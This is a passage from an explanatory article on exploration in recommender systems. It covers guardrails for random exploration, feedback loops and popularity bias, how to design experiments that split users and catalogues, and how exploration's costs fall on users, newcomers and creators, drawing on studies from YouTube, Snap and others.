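For the last case, *ConAlign* (2026) describes a system that tags responses to randomly inserted items and stores them separately from the ordinary log, which prevents a later team from mixing the two by accident.

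### Guardrails

- **Set a relevance floor before the random draw.** Items below it then have a propensity of zero, and the log should say so. Filters can matter a great deal. When Airbnb removed a check that compared each photo with the listing's description, 5.3 times as many misleading photos passed, many of them pictures of nearby attractions.

- **Cap exploration per person.** With ε = 5%, a session of 20 recommendations contains one random item on average, but 7.5% of sessions contain three or more. A cap of two would prevent those. It also changes the propensities, because a person who has reached the cap can't receive another random item.

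- **List the content that exploration may never use.** The list should include anything that has failed a quality or policy review, topics the person has paused or removed, and material that could do harm if the guess is wrong, such as graphic violence or posts about self-harm. What the system learns from one more click can't justify showing these at random.

- **Let people turn exploration down.** The switchable exploration layer in *Exploration on Demand* (2025) produced the most varied and unexpected lists in its tests, but conventional collaborative filtering was far more relevant. Some people will want that trade and others won't.

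- **Fix a stopping rule in advance.** The streaming service removes or moves its random row if a live test shows a significant fall in engagement. A small test will rarely find a significant fall even when there is one, so the team should first decide the largest loss it would accept and then run the test long enough to detect it.

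## Measuring what exploration gains, what it costs and who pays

A team can judge the losses from exploration only by comparing the results with what would happen without it. The usual alternative is a recommender that engineers keep retraining on users' responses to its own recommendations.

### The feedback loop

Suppose a music service adds two songs, A and B, and listeners like each one on 10% of plays. The service plays each song once, and by chance A gets a like and B doesn't. It then retrains after every 300 plays. The table shows the expected results when the service divides plays in proportion to each song's likes plus one, and when it always plays the song with more likes per play.

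| Round | Proportional rule: plays of A and B | Total likes | Highest-rate rule: plays of A and B | Total likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 and 100 | 21 and 10 | 300 and 0 | 31 and 0 |
| 2 | 200 and 100 | 41 and 20 | 300 and 0 | 61 and 0 |
| 3 | 200 and 100 | 61 and 30 | 300 and 0 | 91 and 0 |

The proportional rule preserves the lead A gained by luck, while the highest-rate rule gives A every later play. Researchers call this advantage for already popular items "popularity bias". Under the highest-rate rule, the estimate for B stays at 0% because it rests on a single play. The estimate for A settles near the correct 10%. Because the system now plays only A, its predictions match its own log, and a test on that log can't reveal the mistake about B. If 5% of plays went to a randomly chosen song, B would get about 22 plays in three rounds and would have only a 10% chance of still having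 no likes.

B's musician loses an audience here, although listeners lose nothing because A is as good as B. If listeners would have liked B 20% of the time, they would also miss out on about 30 likes per round.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated the feedback loop for 100 users with fixed tastes. Each run lasted 100 steps and added ten new items at every step, according to *T-RECS* (2021), a simulation tool that re-creates the study. At each step, every user chose one item based on their own tastes and the item's place in the list. The study paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how far their choices overlapped. It then subtracted the overlap that ideal recommendations would have produced, since people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices.

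The excess overlap was small and soon disappeared when the recommenders trained only once, but it kept growing when they retrained at every step, without a matching gain in how much users valued their choices. This happened with recommendations based on popularity, content, friends and past behaviour, but not with random ones. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data reduced the overlap and made users better off.

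#### Evidence from real data

Later work on real data supports part of this account. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which Jadidinejad and colleagues used a dataset of randomly shown items and found a strong correlation between a deployed recommender and new models trained or tested on the feedback it had collected. *Evaluating Online Bandit Exploration In Large-Scale Recommender System* (Guo, Naeff and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of the loop in Meta's short-video service. The more active a user was, the clearer it became which topics might interest them, but the standard recommender did not seem to try those topics.

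Other findings weaken the claim that recommenders narrow what each person sees. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a field experiment in which showing customers their recently viewed products made a shop's overall sales less diverse but did not affect the diversity of individual customers' purchases. In another experiment covered by the survey, the retailer Wayfair gave 95% of customers its own recommender and 5% a popularity ranking. Customers given Wayfair's recommender searched and clicked more and were more likely to buy something. Neither experiment isolated the effect of repeated retraining, so they do not refute the simulation, but they do limit how far it generalises.

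### Why splitting only the users misses part of the benefit

The standard live test randomly assigns users to a group with exploration or a control group without it. Both groups choose from the same catalogue. When the exploring group discovers a good new song, the song collects likes, and the recommender starts playing it to the control group too.

Suppose exploration costs the people who take part 0.2% of their engagement, and the items it discovers are worth 0.5% to everyone.

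| | Cost of exploring | Value of discoveries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring group | −0.2% | +0.5% | +0.3% |
| Control group | 0 | +0.5% | +0.5% |
| Measured difference | −0.2% | 0 | −0.2% |

The test reports a loss of 0.2%, although exploration has left everyone better off than they would have been if nobody had explored.

The groups usually share a ranking model as well, so the control group benefits from what the model learns from exploration. Guo and colleagues tested this with an exploration bonus for topics that a user had seldom been shown. For the first three weeks, one model trained on everyone's data served both groups. The exploring group's video plays rose above the control group's, but the lead then began to shrink. For the next two weeks, each group had a model trained only on its own users' data, and the lead grew again, to around 0.5%.

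Leakage through the model would produce that pattern. But novelty may explain some of the early rise, and the groups still shared a catalogue throughout.

*PIE* (2023) reports a four-week test on Facebook Watch that separated the effect of showing exploratory videos from the effect of training on exploration data. One group saw exploratory videos, one had a model trained on exploration data, one had both, and a control group had neither. The combination had no significant effect on video consumption or on daily or weekly retention. Exploratory videos alone raised a measure of connection between users and creators by 0.55%. Four weeks may be too short to detect a change in retention, but the result is a reason not to assume that exploration always benefits users.

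### Splitting the users and the catalogue together

Su and colleagues divide both users and items between the test groups, so that what one group's exploration reveals about an item cannot affect the other group's recommendations. On a service with 100 million users and 10 million items, for example, 5% of users explore 5% of the items, while a control group has a different 5% of users and items. Neither group can see the other's items. Each group has ten users per item, the same ratio as in a full launch. If 5% of users explored the whole catalogue instead, each item would get only a twentieth of the attention it would get at launch.

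This design can measure the number of discoverable items, those that reach a set level of exposure or engagement. Su and colleagues found that this number rose by about 50% over three months. Their evidence that a larger catalogue benefits users comes from the separate four-week test in which they removed part of the catalogue at random. Together, the two results suggest a long-term gain from exploration but don't measure it directly. A random cut also removes established favourites, which users may miss more than they would value the same number of newly discovered items.

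The same split can measure effects on creators. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a system that sends each new item to 200 users and tracks the number of creators who are active each day. It also tracks how many items reach far more than 200 people, because that means the ordinary recommender has started recommending them. Splitting only the creators is a problem because items from both groups still compete for places in the same lists. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) warns that several existing designs of this kind can give biased results.

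#### Objections to the design

Gudmundsson and colleagues considered the joint split for Pinterest and rejected it for three reasons. Dividing every collection of images, videos and products across three parts of the service would cost too much. A test on part of the catalogue can't accurately measure how users would respond to the whole. And because a smaller catalogue makes the service worse, the company could run fewer experiments at once.

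They split only the users and count engagement with little-explored items. The control group also sees some of the items that exploration discovers, so the measured gain is too small. They consider this effect minor, partly because an item stops being counted the day after it has proved successful. Pinterest measures the lasting value to users with its long-running holdout of new content.

In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from a smaller catalogue. They ran the design at Snap with no treatment, so every group had the same recommender. They limited only new and little-explored posts and compared each group with 10% of viewers who saw posts from 70% of creators.

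| Engagement with new and little-explored posts | 10% of viewers, 10% of creators | 2% of viewers, 2% of creators |
|---|---|---|
| Views | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| View time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Posts watched to the end | −19.0% | −41.8% |

The effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large, and engagement with established posts rose slightly. But exploration experiments are meant to measure effects on new posts, and the losses there are as large as many of the effects these experiments are designed to detect.

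The explanation is that a recommender shows the best match it can find, and a smaller pool has a worse best match. One might expect this to matter less on a huge platform, where even 2% of the catalogue is a lot of items. Shen and colleagues prove that this depends on how exceptional the very best matches are. If a few matches are far better than the rest (a heavy-tailed distribution), a group that keeps a share p of the catalogue loses about

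1 − p^(1/α)

of the quality of its best match, where a lower α means that the best matches stand out more. The size of the catalogue does not appear in the formula, so growth does not help. With α = 9.2, the value they fitted to posts watched to the end, even a group with half the catalogue would lose 7%. A team that tolerates a loss of only 5% therefore can't use the design for that measure, because two separate groups can't each have more than half. If the team tolerates 10%, each group needs 21% to 38% of all users and creators, depending on the measure, which leaves room for only one or two experiments at a time.

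The data can't establish that match quality is heavy-tailed, and the formula underestimated the losses in the 2% group. In a real experiment, both groups have equally small catalogues, so most of the loss cancels out of the difference between them. The estimate still describes a service whose content is weaker than it would be after launch, and it is less precise when the groups are small.

When the joint split has too many drawbacks, Shen and colleagues suggest splitting by community if the catalogue divides into nearly separate parts, or alternating the whole service between versions. Alternating seems poorly suited to testing exploration, because items discovered in one period remain available in the next.

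### What live systems gained and lost

*Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) reports both the gains and the losses from exploration on YouTube. The system sorts users with similar tastes into thousands of groups, links each group to promising new videos, and updates its estimates within about 45 minutes of a typical viewing. In its first application, the system used 1% or 2% of traffic to explore about a million recent videos in a fixed place on the screen. The remaining traffic received only the videos that had done well.

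| Version | Engagement, exploring traffic | Engagement, other traffic | Engagement with new videos, other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 user groups, 1% exploring | −0.16% | +0.08% | +5.25% |
| 30,000 user groups, three times the videos, 2% exploring | −0.19% | +0.15% | +8.33% |

Across all traffic, the larger version's gain is 98% of 0.15%, or 0.147%, and its loss is 2% of 0.19%, or 0.004%. A longer test, over several weeks, found a 0.04% rise in daily active users. Some of the gain might have come simply from adding another source of videos. But the test split users but not videos, so successful videos could also reach the comparison group, which would make the measured gain too small.

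The second application aimed to show users more of the catalogue. It explored about ten million new videos and used the joint split, with a tenth of the videos and 6% of users in each experiment. More videos passed each threshold of daily impressions, and overall engagement fell by only 0.05%. Yi and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to the larger share of traffic, which let the system find good videos sooner. They did not measure whether showing more of the catalogue later benefited users.

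Exploration produces worse results when the system learns slowly. When the team deliberately delayed updates by 20 minutes, the click rate on explored videos fell by 2.8% and their total reward, a combined measure of satisfaction and engagement, fell by 11.8%. A 40-minute delay reduced them by 4.4% and 22.8%.

Exploration may also benefit the person exploring. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, argue that people value discovering new interests and tire of repetition. One of their methods multiplies the training reward when someone enjoys an item on a topic that is new to them. If the multiplier is 3, an enjoyable surprise worth 2 points counts as 6, while an unwelcome one worth 0 still counts as 0. An additive bonus would reward both. They also report that serendipity (recommendations that are both surprising and relevant) correlates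 with casual users becoming regular ones, though this doesn't prove that the surprises caused the change.

Newer live tests suggest that careful targeting can reduce how much exploration worsens recommendations. *Epinet for Content Cold Start* (2024) reports more likes and completed views per impression for videos with fewer than 10,000 impressions, and a large shift of traffic towards the least-seen videos. Wang and colleagues also used the joint split in the Google test that withheld new videos from people unlikely to enjoy them, and found that satisfaction with the explored videos rose.

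### Who bears the cost

#### Measured losses

People in YouTube's exploring traffic lost 0.16% to 0.19% of their engagement on average. YouTube frequently changed which users were in this traffic, so the loss did not fall permanently on the same people. But an average fall of 0.16% could mean that everyone lost a little or that one person in a hundred lost 16%, so a team should also report results for the worst-served users.

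Creators can lose too, though the clearest measurement is of losses caused by an experiment. At Snap, Shen and colleagues changed the recommendations only by limiting which viewers could see which creators' posts. Creators in a group with 10% of creators and 10% of viewers received 32.1% less view time on new and little-explored posts than creators with access to 70% of viewers, and submitted 2.4% fewer posts. In the 2% group, view time was 46.3% lower and submissions were 3.6% lower.

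Exploration also takes some traffic from established creators. In the *Epinet for Content Cold Start* test, videos with more impressions lost a modest share. Whether this is harmful depends on whether those videos reached their position through merit or an early advantage.

#### Inferred losses

The evidence on **newcomers** is mostly theoretical. In the model of departing users described earlier, one bad recommendation ends the visit. The bonus that Guo and colleagues used depends on how often each person has seen a topic. After 10 recommendations, one of them about cooking, a person's cooking bonus is about 16 times as large as it would be after 10,000 recommendations, 1,000 of them about cooking. A newcomer's feed would therefore change much more than a long-time user's, unless the service caps the bonus.

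Outside researchers can check whether new users get more weak or unsuitable items by opening new accounts and comparing their default feeds with those of established accounts. This audit measures what users are shown but not whether it harms them, because scripted accounts don't reveal whether real users would be disappointed or leave. It also can't distinguish exploration from ordinary popularity ranking unless the service labels exploratory items.

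People with minority tastes are mainly at risk from too little exploration. In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, users who got less value from their recommendations generally also had more excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. This would happen if the system steered people with unusual tastes towards the majority's choices. The simulation does not show how many real users lose out this way, or by how much.

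Early luck may decide which **small creators** succeed. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues, 2025) simulates a new platform with 100 creators and 49,500 users who all agree on which creators are better. Each user follows a recommended creator only if that creator is better than everyone the user already follows, so nobody will follow the second-best creator if everyone sees the best one first.

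Their remedy is to show each user two creators and to balance the order, so that equal numbers of users see A before B and B before A. With n creators and k users for each ordered pair, the creator ranked i-th in quality then has

k(2n − i − 1)

followers. Here k is 5, so the best creator has 990 followers, the second best 985 and the last 495, which matches their order of quality exactly. The platform can then return to its usual recommendations.

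Jaoua and colleagues call an outcome fair to the i-th best creator if that creator finishes i-th or higher by number of followers. With the balanced start, each creator got a fair outcome in at least 80% of runs, and user satisfaction did not fall. Random exploration alone did little for fairness. Without the balanced start, the least fortunate creator got a fair outcome in 58% of runs under random recommendations and 57% under popularity-based ones.

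The advantage depends on starting early. In simulations that began with part of the real rating history of 100 films, the advantage had disappeared by the time the history included about 5% of the ratings. With more history, the balanced start did worse than popularity-based recommendations, especially for the lowest-quality films.

The method also needs many users. If one decision in ten goes the wrong way, the formula requires about 22 users per ordered pair to be 95% sure that the better creator comes out ahead. For 100 creators, that means roughly 218,000 users. With 10,000 creators there are almost 100 million ordered pairs, so a large platform could use the method only within small groups of similar creators. All the simulated users agree on quality, so the main results don't show whether the method would treat a creator with a small but devoted audience fairly.
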